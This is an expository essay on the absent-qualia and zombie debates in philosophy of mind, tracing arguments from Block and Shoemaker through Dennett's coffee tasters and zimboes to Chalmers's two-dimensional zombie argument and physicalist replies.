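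Block agreed that a brain, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff", seems no better suited to feeling than a crowd of little men. But each of us has a brain and has feelings, so we know that brains can have them, while we don't know whether crowds can. The system's winces don't show that it feels pain, because Block's little men were trained to reproduce a person's winces, and that training explains the winces well enough without any pain.

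These points show that we have little reason to believe that the China system feels pain, but that is not a reason to believe it doesn't. Block therefore put the burden of proof on functionalists. Their theory has a consequence that seems absurd, so they need good independent grounds for it before asking anyone to accept it. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) adds that the argument requires only that China could run the organisation without being in pain, and notes that some functionalists had returned to physical accounts of qualia, largely because of considerations like these. Physicalists could make that move because China, unlike Campbell's imitation man, is physically nothing like the woman.

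### Shoemaker's reply: we know that we are in pain

In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker (1975) replied to Block and Fodor's short argument, before Block had published the China case. He pointed out that pain affects the mind as well as behaviour. The woman's toothache makes her wince and think that something is wrong with her tooth. It also makes her believe that she is in a state with a certain unpleasant feel. Any state that plays the whole causal role of pain must produce that belief too.

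1. Pain tends to cause the belief that one is in a state that feels a certain way.
2. A state with the same causal role as pain would tend to cause the same belief, as well as the same behaviour.
3. So if such a state could lack any feel, the feel of pain would make no difference to what anyone believes or does.
4. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
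5. We do know how our pains feel.
6. So no state that plays the whole role of pain can lack a feel.

Shoemaker argues that a brain scan would not settle whether a man who complains of toothache feels pain. Suppose the scan shows that he lacks a neural state that the rest of us have whenever we believe we are in pain. Shoemaker asks how we know that our own state is the one that feels like pain. Our only evidence is our behaviour and introspection, and if that is enough in our case, it is enough in his, because he has both too.

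Shoemaker denied that he was relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a statement nobody could check has no meaning, though his argument may sound like it. His opponents think a feel is essential to pain, and he replied that they must then mean the feel that people ordinarily know about when they say how they are feeling. If they mean something no one could ever detect, it would make sense to say that pain does not need it. Step 4 does assume a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about a thing only if it affects us.

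Someone might object to step 2 that a belief about a particular feel can't be part of a purely causal description of pain if it can only be defined by mentioning that feel. Shoemaker answered that the argument needs only a more general belief, namely that pain makes a reflective person believe she is in a state with some feel or other. He saw no reason why a functionalist could not define that belief by its causes and effects.

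### Genuine pain and its substitute

In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that we know how our pains feel and was willing to accept a causal theory of knowledge, but he rejected step 3. Suppose the China system has "ersatz pain", Block's term for a state that does everything pain does but has no feel. We could learn nothing from its existence about how our own pain works. The feel of the woman's toothache may be what makes her believe she is in pain, even if radio signals produce the corresponding belief in the China system.

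Block compared the feel to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could carry out the same operations without fluid, but that doesn't mean the fluid in the hydraulic one does nothing. Similarly, some mousetraps have no springs, but in those that do, the spring still catches the mouse. Block thought Shoemaker had pictured qualia as something like the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, which has no effect on how the computer works, so nobody outside could ever discover it. Someone who believes in absent qualia need not think of qualia that way.

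Block distinguished two readings of the claim that a feel is independent of pain's causal powers. It could mean that genuine pain might lose its feel and still have the same effects. Nobody could then know about the feel, but the possibility of ersatz pain does not imply that this could happen. The claim could also mean only that some other state might play pain's causal role without a feel. The possibility of ersatz pain does imply this, but it does not entitle Shoemaker to conclude that the feel is unknowable. The two readings are equivalent if pain just is its causal role, but that is the functionalist thesis in dispute.

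The modest claim about ersatz pain would still refute functionalism, but Block did not say he had shown that ersatz pain is possible. He illustrated it with a single little man who looks up her states in an enormous table, much like John Searle's Chinese room, published the same year. Block conceded that this system seems to lack thought as much as feeling. He also warned that intuitions about these cases are easy to manipulate, and said the example should not by itself convince anyone.

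Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981), though he agreed with Block that functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind if ersatz pain were possible. In his earlier paper, he had also asked what entitles the woman to reject the suggestion that her own pain is ersatz, if ersatz pain would produce the same beliefs. Block's distinction leaves this question open, because although the feel may well cause her belief, she would have believed the same thing without it.

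Block's side has a reasonable answer. A wife can know that the man at the door is her husband even though an identical twin, if he had one, would have fooled her. She knows because her husband is there and causes her belief. The abstract of *Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States*, a later thesis on the dispute, defends a similar view: a person and her functional twin may have different enough grounds for belief that she can be secure in her knowledge of her own states even if the twin is not. But if knowledge requires being able to tell the real thing from a perfect imitation, this answer does not defeat Shoemaker's argument.

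Block was right about step 3, at least for copies built differently from us. The possibility of a crowd with ersatz pain does not mean that the woman's pain has no effects. So neither Shoemaker nor Block proved whether the China system would feel anything.

Campbell and Kirk can't use Block's answer so easily. In the China system, radio signals replace something in the woman, just as electricity replaces the fluid. The imitation man contains no such substitute, because every physical part and process in his brain is the same as in hers. If those processes are enough to make him believe that his tooth hurts, they should be enough to make her believe that hers does, and her feeling seems to contribute nothing to the belief. Shoemaker's argument is therefore stronger against an exact physical copy than against the functional copies it was written about. Someone who thinks an exact copy could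 lack feeling must either identify something that the feeling does or reject step 4 and explain how we can know about a feeling that has no effects.

### A functionalist who keeps the feel of pain

Shoemaker thought that the feel of pain was real. Step 5 relies on our knowing that our pains feel a certain way, so someone who denied that they feel like anything could not use the argument as it stands. In a later paper, *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, he calls the felt character of an experience "self-intimating", meaning that by its nature it makes the person having the experience aware of it, at least if she reflects.

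He even accepted that two people with the same functional organisation might have different colour experiences. His example is a man called George, who reports one day that the bands of colour at the two ends of the spectrum have changed places. His behaviour supports his report, since he now easily tells apart some shades he used to confuse, and confuses others he used to tell apart. Later the next pair of bands swaps, and then the middle pair. After the third change George sorts and compares colours exactly as he did at the start, but every colour looks to him the way its opposite once did. If this could happen to one man over time, it seems that two people could differ in the same way from birth without anyone noticing.

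Shoemaker concluded that a functionalist can't define the particular way that blue looks to George. But he thought a functionalist could define what it is for two experiences to feel alike, which is that they tend to make a person believe that the things he is perceiving are alike. A functionalist could then say what makes a state a felt state at all, without saying which feel it has. Shoemaker found it much less clear that pains could be swapped as colours can, and he left open whether his account of likeness applied to them. But he was sure that a functional copy of the woman could not be in a state with the whole causal role of her toothache and feel nothing.

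## Dennett's argument that nothing is missing from the copy, 1988–1995

Shoemaker defended functionalism by finding room in it for the feel of pain. Ryle's former student Daniel Dennett thought functionalists should never have made the offer. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, wrote that they kept promising to account for qualia when they ought to have asked "What qualia?" (His title uses a verb from a joke dictionary, in which to quine something real is to deny resolutely that it exists or matters.)

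Dennett accepted that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties. If coffee tastes bitter to the woman with toothache, that is because something happening in her has some property or other. He rejected the belief that such properties are special. The tradition he was attacking held that the taste of her coffee is intrinsic, private and ineffable (beyond description), as in the richer sense of "qualia", and that she is aware of it directly, without inferring it from evidence.

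Many people share the intuition behind this list. To illustrate it, Dennett imagines a winery that replaces its human tasters with a machine. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, and the machine prints a chemical analysis and a remark about a velvety Pinot that lacks stamina. Its verdicts might be more accurate and consistent than any person's. Anyone who is still sure that the machine could never have what we have when we taste wine believes in qualia in Dennett's sense.

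Dennett wanted people who appealed to qualia to carry the burden of proof. No biologist today would take it for granted that the idea of an *élan vital*, the special force that supposedly made living things alive, makes sense. He wanted the word "qualia" to arouse the same suspicion.

### The coffee tasters

Dennett's best-known example is about Chase and Sanborn, two tasters who make sure that the flavour of Maxwell House coffee never changes. After six years, Chase admits that he no longer enjoys the work. He says the coffee tastes just as it did when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn has also stopped liking the coffee, but he says it now tastes different to him and he would still love the old taste. Since the other tasters all agree that the coffee hasn't changed, he thinks something must have gone wrong with his taste buds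 or some other part of his perceptual system.

Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have drifted so slowly that he never noticed, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed without his knowing it, so that he misremembers the old taste, much as adults misremember the size of their old school desks. Or each man may have changed a little in both ways. Neither can find out by taking another sip, because he would have to compare the new taste with his memory of the old one, and that memory may be wrong.

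Other people can test what Chase and Sanborn say. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee twice within a few minutes in a blind tasting, nobody should trust his claim that it tastes as it did six years ago. If physiologists found a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, that would support his story. But these tests can only pick out the extreme cases. What Chase says and does depends on both his qualia and his reactions to them, and the tests measure only the combined result.

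Even a complete theory of the brain might not settle whether someone's qualia have changed. Suppose a surgeon crosses the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him, and he gradually adapts until he behaves exactly as he did before the operation. Physiologists find that the adaptation took place where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. If this comparison comes before the qualia, sugar tastes sweet to him again. If it comes afterwards, sugar still tastes salty, but his memories have adjusted and he no longer notices anything odd. The physiologists could know every detail of the process without knowing where in it to put the qualia, and Chase couldn't tell them.

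Dennett thought this left believers in qualia with two unattractive options. They can say that the taste is separate from Chase's reactions to it. Then Chase can tell whether his qualia have changed no better than he can tell whether the room has warmed up, so he does not apprehend them directly. Or they can agree with Chase's wife, who tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker reasons similarly when he says that beer must taste different to him now, because nobody could like the taste of the first sip. But if a change in someone's reactions is enough to change the taste, the taste depends on those reactions and is not intrinsic.

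Real patients raise similar difficulties. In 1966 Geschwind and Fusillo described a man who could match and sort colours without error but could not name the colours he saw and was unaware of the problem. A patient of Meadows complained that everything looked black or grey, yet he guessed colours correctly about half the time. Dennett found that some philosophers had firm but conflicting opinions about what had happened to such patients' qualia. He took this as evidence that our everyday idea of how things look and taste is confused.

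This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know by introspection alone that an experience has stayed the same for six years. It is weaker against the woman with toothache, who can say that she knows how it is with her right now without comparing this toothache with any other. Dennett expected this reply and asked what point it had if nothing followed from it, for example about whether Chase or Sanborn was right. But it does follow from her being in pain now that she has a reason to want the pain to stop, however bad her memory is.

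Dennett also saw no reason to think there must be a right answer about Chase, even one that nobody can find. He compared Chase with people who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down. They adapt remarkably well after several days, but if asked whether they have turned the picture the right way up or turned the rest of their minds upside down to match, they may not know what to say. Dennett thought this question need not have an answer either. That seems plausible, but these people can still see. Similarly, Chase's coffee still tastes of something, though there may be no fact about whether it tastes the same as it used to.

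Dennett denied that experiences are ineffable, so he had to explain why they seem to be. He described an old spies' trick of tearing a Jell-O box in two and giving each agent one half. The torn edge is so irregular that the only practical way to identify the shape that fits it is to hold up the other half. Dennett thought tastes and sounds are like this. A coffee drinker's nervous system responds to a very complicated property of coffee, and she can refer to that property only as the one she responds to in this way.

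Training can change which experiences seem simple. The open low string of a guitar seems at first to make a single sound. After a player touches it lightly at the octave to bring out the overtone, then plucks the open string again, she can hear that overtone within the original note. Dennett inferred that an experience seems simple when we cannot currently tell its parts apart.

Someone who uses "qualia" only for what an experience is like can accept all this. Dennett was suspicious of such modest definitions. Shoemaker had defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences alike or different, and Dennett asked which features those were. Some of his own visual states were alike in making him think about going to bed, and he could notice this by introspection, but he questioned whether it was a phenomenal feature. He thought the word "phenomenal" led back to the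 four properties he had rejected. He was right that the word is hard to define, but people can understand a word from examples, and a toothache is a good example of what Shoemaker meant.

### The Cartesian theatre

Chase's surgery raised a problem because nobody could say where in his brain the qualia appeared. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that there is no such place. Descartes believed that the senses send messages to the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain, which passes them to the immaterial mind. Few people believe this now, but Dennett thought many scientists still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, as if a small spectator were watching a stage. He called this the Cartesian theatre. If the spectator needs a mind to follow the show, that mind has to be explained too.

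The following year Dennett and Kinsbourne, a neurologist, argued against the theatre using the timing of perception. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process what we see than what we hear. For a flash and a bang about ten metres away, the two differences roughly cancel out, judging by how quickly people press a button in response to each. But the button press is only one possible endpoint for the comparison. The flash might reach one part of the brain first while the bang reaches another part first. Without a theatre, neither arrival settles which one the person experienced first.

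Their alternative is the multiple drafts model. Different parts of the brain register an object's shape, colour and movement at different times. Once one part has registered a feature, the brain doesn't have to present that feature again to a central audience. Over hundreds of milliseconds, the brain adds to these results and overwrites them, much as a writer revises several drafts at once. Some drafts leave traces in memory, speech or action, and others disappear. What a person reports depends partly on when someone asks her, and no single draft is the official record of what she experienced.

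They applied the model to an illusion called colour phi. When two spots a short distance apart light up briefly, one after the other, people see a single spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots were different colours, and Kolers and von Grünau tried it in 1976. If the first spot is red and the second is green, people see a red spot that starts to move and abruptly turns green halfway across. But the brain can't add the right colour until it has registered the second spot, so it seems to add the change too late for people to see it halfway across.

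There are two obvious explanations. In the Orwellian one, named after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite old newspapers, the person experiences two separate spots and her brain then replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. In the Stalinesque one, named after Stalin's show trials, her brain makes up the movement before she experiences anything, so she only ever experiences a moving spot. She would report a moving spot in both cases. Dennett argued that observing her brain would not show which explanation was right either, because both can include the same times for when it registered each spot and when it added the movement. The explanations would then differ only in which events were conscious, and he concluded that there was no fact about which one was correct.

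In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne raised a further problem for each explanation. If the brain holds a scene back in case it needs revising, how long must it wait before the scene becomes conscious? And why isn't everyone's experience a jumble if each small judgement is conscious as soon as the brain makes it?

A critic may say that Dennett has shown only that nobody could find out which explanation is true. To get his stronger conclusion, he has to deny that something could be conscious for a moment and leave no trace in anything the person later believes or reports. That denial is close to the verificationism that Shoemaker disowned. Still, it is reasonable to doubt that consciousness begins at an exact instant, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald.

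A man can be bald without there being an exact moment when he became bald, and the woman's toothache may be just as real even if it had no exact beginning. Dennett and Kinsbourne were writing about intervals of up to several hundred milliseconds, while her toothache lasts all night. The copy argument also does not depend on a Cartesian theatre, because a dualist can accept the multiple drafts model, say that experience accompanies the whole process, and ask whether the same process could occur without experience.

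### Zombies that think they are conscious

Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, imagined a planet of people who behave very much as we do but have no experience. He agreed that a zombie raised among us might learn to talk about consciousness, but thought a planet of zombies could never have invented such talk. He thought zombies might have a word for waking up with false memories, but would be puzzled by our debate about whether dreams are experiences. They would also make no sense of the shots in the *Terminator* films that show the robot's view with readouts along the bottom, he thought, because they would have no concept of seeing something internally.

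In the symposium that followed, Flanagan and Polger (1995) replied in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* that zombies could have invented these words, though they thought it "highly unlikely" that such a vocabulary would develop. Zombies who kept bumping into trees might use "seeing" for pointing one's eyes in the right direction, and might use "dreams" for the stories they told in the morning after their speech centres had been active overnight.

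In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) thought that philosophers who doubted zombies would invent words for the mind had lost track of their own definition of a zombie. If zombies behave exactly as we do, they are as likely as we are to invent such words. His students had made a cruder version of the mistake, supposing that zombies would pull their hands off a hot stove but would not be upset by remembering the burn.

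Dennett is right about exact copies, because the inhabitants of a physical duplicate of our world would say everything we say. Flanagan and Polger's estimate makes more sense as a guess about intelligent creatures that have no experience and aren't duplicates of anyone, but we can't learn anything about copies from such a guess.

To guard against the mistake, Dennett used *zimbo*, a word he had introduced in 1991 for a zombie that also has states about its own states. A zimbo can register a damaged tooth, register that it has done so, and wonder why this bothers it so much. Only a zimbo could pass for the woman in a long conversation, because someone might ask what it was like to answer the previous question.

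1. An exact copy of the woman can reflect on its own states just as she reflects on hers.
2. So for every belief she has about her pain, the copy has a state that plays the same part in what it says and does and in what it goes on to think.
3. If these abilities are what we mean by consciousness, the copy is conscious and is not a zombie.
4. If we mean something else, it is something unconnected with anything familiar, and neither we nor the copy could ever discover that the copy lacked it.
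5. So either the idea of a zombie contradicts itself or the supposed difference between zombies and us is empty.

Dennett thought that identical behaviour alone established step 1. That is doubtful, since Block's little man with his enormous table might give all the right answers without reflecting on anything. But the step holds for an atom-for-atom copy, at least if reflecting means having states with the right causes and effects.

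In *Could Daniel Dennett Be a Zombie?*, Kearns objects that belief requires consciousness, so Dennett begs the question when he describes a zombie as believing that it isn't one. Dennett can answer that he needs only states that function as beliefs do, which he marks with a small *z*, as Moody had done. Kearns also denies that zombies could have brains like ours, because he thinks such a brain is enough for consciousness. But then he already agrees with Dennett that a zombie that copies a person atom for atom is impossible.

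Step 4 is more controversial. Dennett's opponents think the hurting is the most familiar thing about a toothache, and that the zimbo lacks it.

Flanagan and Polger pressed this point by asking what feelings are for. An animal could have sensors that detect damage and set off the right movements without feeling pain. A male luna moth flies for miles towards a female whose scent it has picked up, and Flanagan and Polger saw no advantage in its feeling lust as well.

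Dennett agreed about the moth, seeing no reason to think it feels lust, but he thought creatures like us are more complicated. Damage may set off a simple response in an insect, while the woman can override hers and keep still for the dentist. The conflict between this response and her other aims has many effects. She dwells on how awful the pain is, complains about it, resolves to look after her teeth and remembers the drill. Dennett thought the feeling consisted only of such effects and the states that produce them. A zimbo would have all these effects and states, and would wonder why its pains had to hurt.

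In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett wrote "We're all zombies" and warned in a footnote against quoting this out of context. He meant that people have everything a zimbo has, and that nobody has the mysterious extra thing zombies are supposed to lack.

Flanagan and Polger could accept Dennett's whole account of the dentist's chair and still ask why any of it feels like something. Dennett thought this question came from a fallacy of subtraction, in which people imagine taking away the effects of pain and assume that the pain itself is left.

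### Health, life and pain

Flanagan used the name "conscious inessentialism" for the view that a creature without consciousness could in principle do anything intelligent that we do consciously. Dennett made up a parallel doctrine, "health inessentialism", which says that although we need to be healthy to pole-vault or swim the English Channel, something that wasn't healthy at all could in principle do both. It would be silly to ask what health is for in that case, because health isn't an extra part that could be missing from a body whose organs all worked perfectly. Dennett thought it was just as silly to imagine removing consciousness while leaving every cognitive system intact.

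Dennett's comparison with health works if consciousness is a collection of abilities, as he believed. His opponents accept that someone whose body works properly in every respect is healthy, because that is what the word means, but they deny that consciousness is a collection of abilities and that someone whose cognitive systems all work properly must have experience. As a proof, the comparison would assume functionalism, the theory that the copy argument is supposed to test. Dennett instead described it as a plea to consider his suggestion, and admitted that he couldn't establish by reasoning alone that belief in zombies rests on a failure of imagination.

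*Function and Phenomenology* (1995) offers an independent reason to accept his suggestion. It recommends identifying experience with certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, because this is simpler than supposing that experience emerges from them. The identity would also explain why the structure of experience matches the organisation of the brain. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one theory to another, but it doesn't show that the rival theory is contradictory, so this argument leaves open whether a zombie is conceivable.

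Chalmers objects to the comparison between qualia and the *élan vital*. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could make a living thing grow, repair itself and reproduce. Once biologists had shown how mechanisms did these things, a vital force had nothing left to explain, because these functions were what people had wanted to understand. Chalmers argues that pain is different, because we need to explain why it hurts as well as what it makes people do.

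In 1996 Dennett answered Chalmers by imagining a vitalist who calls growth and reproduction the easy problems of life, and insists that biologists who solve them all will still not have explained life itself. We would tell the vitalist that there is nothing more to explain, and Dennett asked why we shouldn't say the same to Chalmers. The comparison reminds us that people can be certain of an extra ingredient and be wrong. But the woman can point to her tooth, whereas the vitalist can't point to anything his opponents have left out. Dennett therefore needs a separate argument that she isn't pointing to anything beyond the functions.

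### Does Dennett leave out the feeling?

Many critics thought that Dennett had explained why people say they are in pain but had left out the pain. In the symposium, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier joked in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* that zombies can be detected only if they are philosophers, and that Dennett is obviously a zombie because his book *Consciousness Explained* doesn't address consciousness at all.

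John Searle made the same complaint in earnest. In a passage from 1992 that Moody quotes, he had called behaviour "simply irrelevant" to whether a system is conscious. Reviewing Dennett's book in 1995, he argued that consciousness is unlike anything science has corrected us about. The sun only seems to go round the earth, but if it seems to someone that she is having conscious experiences, she is having them. Levine had objected in 1983 that a full account of pain's causes and effects still doesn't explain why it feels the way it does.

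Dennett had answered this kind of objection in *Consciousness Explained*, where Otto, a critic he invented to speak for sceptical readers, raises it. Otto looks at a pattern of coloured lines that makes a pinkish ring seem to glow on white paper. He agrees that there is no pink ring on the page, but insists that there really seems to be one. Dennett replies that there is no "real seeming" beyond Otto's judgement that the ring is pink. Once Otto's brain has made that judgement, it doesn't also need to produce something pink for him to look at.

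Dennett would say much the same about toothache. The woman's brain makes a great many judgements about her tooth, which affect everything else she thinks and does. Her pain seems to her to be something more, but he would count that as another judgement. A critic might object that someone can judge that she has a bad tooth while her mouth is numb. But that judgement doesn't keep her awake or make her dread her next mouthful of ice cream, so it lacks the effects Dennett had in mind. The critic has to say that the hurting could still be missing when all the judgements and all their effects are present. Dennett denies this, and neither can find an example that the other has to accept.

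Dennett never thought he was denying that people suffer. In a 2018 letter, he accused the philosopher Galen Strawson of misrepresenting him on this point. Philosophers now usually classify his view as a form of illusionism.

### Dennett's challenge

At the end of his 1995 paper, Dennett challenged defenders of zombies to show that zombies differ from conscious beings, without underestimating what zombies can do. He suggested they check that any difference they propose doesn't also separate zimboes from simpler zombies. Someone who says that a zombie wouldn't dread the dentist fails this test, because a zimbo would behave in every way as if it did.

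Dennett would not accept tradition or other people's belief in zombies as an argument, and he didn't think that calling him a behaviourist refuted his view. Until someone gave him a better reason, he would go on treating zombies as no more respectable than gremlins that have no effects. He promised to apologise handsomely if anyone did, but in his essay on the *Zombic Hunch* he later predicted that the intuition would fade.

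The economist Allin Cottrell (1999) sided with Dennett but conceded that Chalmers avoids the mistake of letting his zombies behave differently from us. He still doubted that repeating "normal behaviour, nothing inside" amounts to conceiving of anything. Anyone can draw a unicorn, and a director could film a man who behaves normally until a surgeon opens his skull and finds sawdust. But nothing in a film about a zombie could show that its hero was one.

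Cottrell suggested trying an easier case first. Suppose the woman wakes up one morning with her senses working normally but without any experience of what she senses. She knows immediately that someone is brewing a dark roast coffee. She sniffs deeply and says "Aah". If she notices that the experience of the smell is missing, it is hard to see why she would go on behaving normally. If she doesn't notice, Cottrell can't make sense of the claim that it is missing.

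A defender of zombies can reply that this case is harder to imagine than a zombie, because the woman still has an inner life in which she might miss the smell. A zombie has no point of view from which anything could be missing, and Cottrell agrees that nobody should try to imagine what it is like to be one. He gives people reason to be less confident that they can picture a zombie, but the copy argument doesn't require anyone to picture one. To show that zombies are inconceivable, Dennett would have to find a contradiction in the description without first assuming that pain is nothing more than what it does.

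## Chalmers's zombie argument and physicalist replies that keep experience, 1996–2017

Chalmers published *The Conscious Mind* in 1996, a year after Dennett asked defenders of zombies for a better argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the book's use of zombies against physicalism the most systematic. Chalmers could see no contradiction in the description of a zombie. He knew this was weak evidence, since people often miss contradictions, and he gave five arguments in support.

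One of Chalmers's arguments uses Block's crowd, in the version where each person does the work of one of the woman's neurons. Chalmers asked readers to agree only that it is an open question whether the crowd would feel anything. If it is, a crowd without experience is conceivable, and he saw no reason why replacing the people with neurons should change that. A physicalist may answer that pain needs the chemistry of neurons, but people could learn that only from experiments, not by reasoning alone.

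### P and not Q

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers states the argument exactly, using P for the complete microphysical truth about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that the woman's tooth hurts.

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
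4. So physicalism is false.

Few philosophers dispute step 3, as long as Q describes experience that somebody has, not experience that somebody lacks. This condition is needed because physicalism is a claim about our world, and it could be true even if some other possible world had all our particles and an extra, non-physical pain.

Chalmers points out that, instead of being a zombie, the copy could have all the woman's experiences except that a patch in the background briefly looks a slightly different shade to it. This avoids some of the oddities of zombies, but it would not satisfy Dennett, who doubted that there is any fact about such a difference if nothing the copy thinks or does depends on it.

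Step 1 uses "conceivable" in the strict sense, so it is true only if even a perfect reasoner could not rule out "P and not Q". Chalmers also thinks that we can imagine such a situation in more and more detail without reaching a contradiction. Some critics doubt this, much as Cottrell did, because everything we picture, such as the wincing or the neurons, would also be present in a conscious person. Chalmers answers that imagining a world without experience is no harder than imagining a world without angels. That seems right if experience can be removed without changing anything else, which Dennett denied.

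Reasoning from P can show that many other things are present. *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem* (Balog 1999) gives an example, following the philosopher Frank Jackson, of an imagined case in which water covers 60% of the Earth's surface.

1. We know from the meaning of the word that water is the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes and oceans.
2. P implies, by way of chemistry, that H2O is that liquid and that H2O covers 60% of the surface.
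3. So someone who knew P and reasoned well enough could work out that water covers 60% of the surface.

Jackson thought that most truths follow from P in this way, but truths about pain seem to be an exception. The meaning of the word "pain" gives us no physical description to use in place of "clear, odourless liquid", because for any such description we can suppose that something fits it but feels nothing.

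Jackson's own example, from 1982, was Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact and reasons perfectly, but she does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks the case is stronger after Mary has seen red, because before then someone might reply that she lacks only the concept of that experience and could work out the rest if she had it. He thinks that even with the concept, she could not always work out from physics what other people experience.

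A person could know all the physical facts (P) and not know that it is now eight o'clock, yet nobody concludes that the time is non-physical. John Perry and others suggest that our knowledge of experience is similar. One answer adds to P a statement of where and when one is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* does for location. That settles the time, but not whether someone else's tooth hurts. Chalmers adds that a historian who knew all the physical facts would know everything about what time it was, whereas an outsider who knew them all might have no idea what Mary's first sight of red would be like.

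### How water could have turned out

Kripke's work on water seems to refute step 2, since we can conceive of water not being H2O, but this is impossible if water is H2O. Chalmers replies that "possible" has two readings here.

We can imagine a planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. We can also treat this as a hypothesis about our own planet. If chemists discovered that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we ought to conclude that water is not H2O. The sentence "water is not H2O" is *primarily possible* because it is true of some possible world when we treat that world as our own.

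We can also describe the other planet using what we know about our own. Our word "water" refers to the stuff in our lakes, which is H2O, so the other planet has no water, only something that looks and tastes like it. No world contains water that is not H2O, so the statement is not *secondarily possible*. Two-dimensional semantics is the theory that every statement has two sets of truth conditions, one for worlds considered as actual and one for worlds considered as alternatives to the actual one.

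Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is therefore thinking of a real possibility, the planet with XYZ, but describing it wrongly. Chalmers thinks all of Kripke's examples work like this. He concludes that whatever a perfect reasoner could not rule out is primarily possible, including a zombie world.

This does not yet refute physicalism, which concerns secondary possibility, or what could have been the case given how things actually are. To get from primary to secondary possibility, Chalmers has to show that P and Q are not like "water", whose primary and secondary intensions differ.

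This is plausible for Q. A liquid can look like water without being water, but a state that felt exactly like toothache would be a toothache. It is less plausible for P. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and in another world a different property might do the same things. Chalmers calls such a property "schmass". If we learned that our own world contained schmass, we would go on calling it mass, but if we consider a schmass world as an alternative to ours, it contains no mass. So when we imagine a physical duplicate of the woman, we may be imagining something that shares only her structure and has different underlying properties.

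Following Bertrand Russell's work of 1927, some philosophers think that physics describes only structure, such as how things are disposed to act on one another, and leaves out the intrinsic nature of the things that have it. Russellian monism is the view that this intrinsic nature accounts for experience. It might consist of very simple experiences, or of properties that make up experience when combined in the right way. A copy of the woman built on schmass might then feel nothing, although a copy with real mass would have to feel what she feels.

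Chalmers accepts that conceiving of zombies cannot rule this view out, so his full argument has a weaker conclusion.

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is also secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

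| Statement | Conceivable | Primarily possible | Secondarily possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | No | No | No |
| There is a flying pig | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water is not H2O | Yes | Yes | No |
| P and not Q, according to Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Russellian monism is true |
| P and not Q, according to a physicalist who accepts step 1 and rejects step 2 | Yes | No | No |

Chalmers grants that Russellian monism is a form of physicalism if the hidden properties count as physical. Many physicalists will still not want to accept it, because it rests on speculation about what lies beneath physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the view does not explain why the property underlying mass in our world should provide for experience when another property in the same role would not.

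### Denying that zombies are conceivable

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, divides physicalists into radicals, who deny that zombies are conceivable, and conservatives, who grant that they are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Those who dismiss experience count as radicals, as does Dennett, who charges that people who believe in zombies have not imagined them properly. Someone who dismisses experience can also object that the argument assumes Q. Chalmers agrees that it does, and that without Q there would be no case for step 4.

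McDermott's *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* (2013) gives a later version of Dennett's charge. McDermott puts an asterisk on any word that may not strictly apply to a zombie. A zombie driver who scrapes a parked van uses his *free will to decide whether to leave a note, and is exactly as likely to leave one as his human counterpart. Zombies also have *pains, which *distract them and which torturers can exploit. McDermott concludes that the concept of a zombie, spelled out in full, is just the concept of a person.

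He compares believers in zombies to people who think banknotes have intrinsic value and try to imagine a world where the notes lack it but everyone treats them as we do. These people have only imagined our own world, because a banknote's value depends entirely on how people treat it. The comparison applies to pain only if functionalism is true, and Dennett's comparison with health has the same weakness.

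A functionalist could say that "pain" means a state with certain causes and effects, which would make a zombie a contradiction in terms. Balog, a physicalist, finds this implausible because when she thinks she is in pain, she is not thinking about how she is disposed to behave. She points out that this is a fact about her concept of pain, and that pain itself may still be a physical or functional state.

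Other physicalists suspect that the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction nobody has noticed yet. Chalmers replies that physics describes only structure and change, and that new discoveries will probably concern only these too. He thinks such discoveries could contradict the claim that a zombie feels nothing only if "feels" referred to some structure or function, a view he has already rejected.

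David Braddon-Mitchell proposed a way to deny step 1 while keeping experience. On his account, "pain" refers to a non-physical property if our world contains a suitable one, and otherwise to a physical state with the right role. If an oracle told us that the world is purely physical, we would conclude that pain was physical, not that nobody had ever been in pain. If the meaning of "pain" guarantees this conclusion, then a purely physical copy of the woman without pain is inconceivable. We can conceive only that dualism might be true, and that zombies would then be possible.

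Chalmers agrees about how we would respond to the oracle, but he doesn't think the meaning of "pain" explains our response. He thinks we would keep our belief in pain because we are surer that we feel pain than we are of any theory. Since we know this from experience, our response doesn't show that anyone could get from the physical facts to the pain by reasoning alone. This seems a fair reply, because the woman could tell the oracle that her tooth hurt without first analysing the word "pain".

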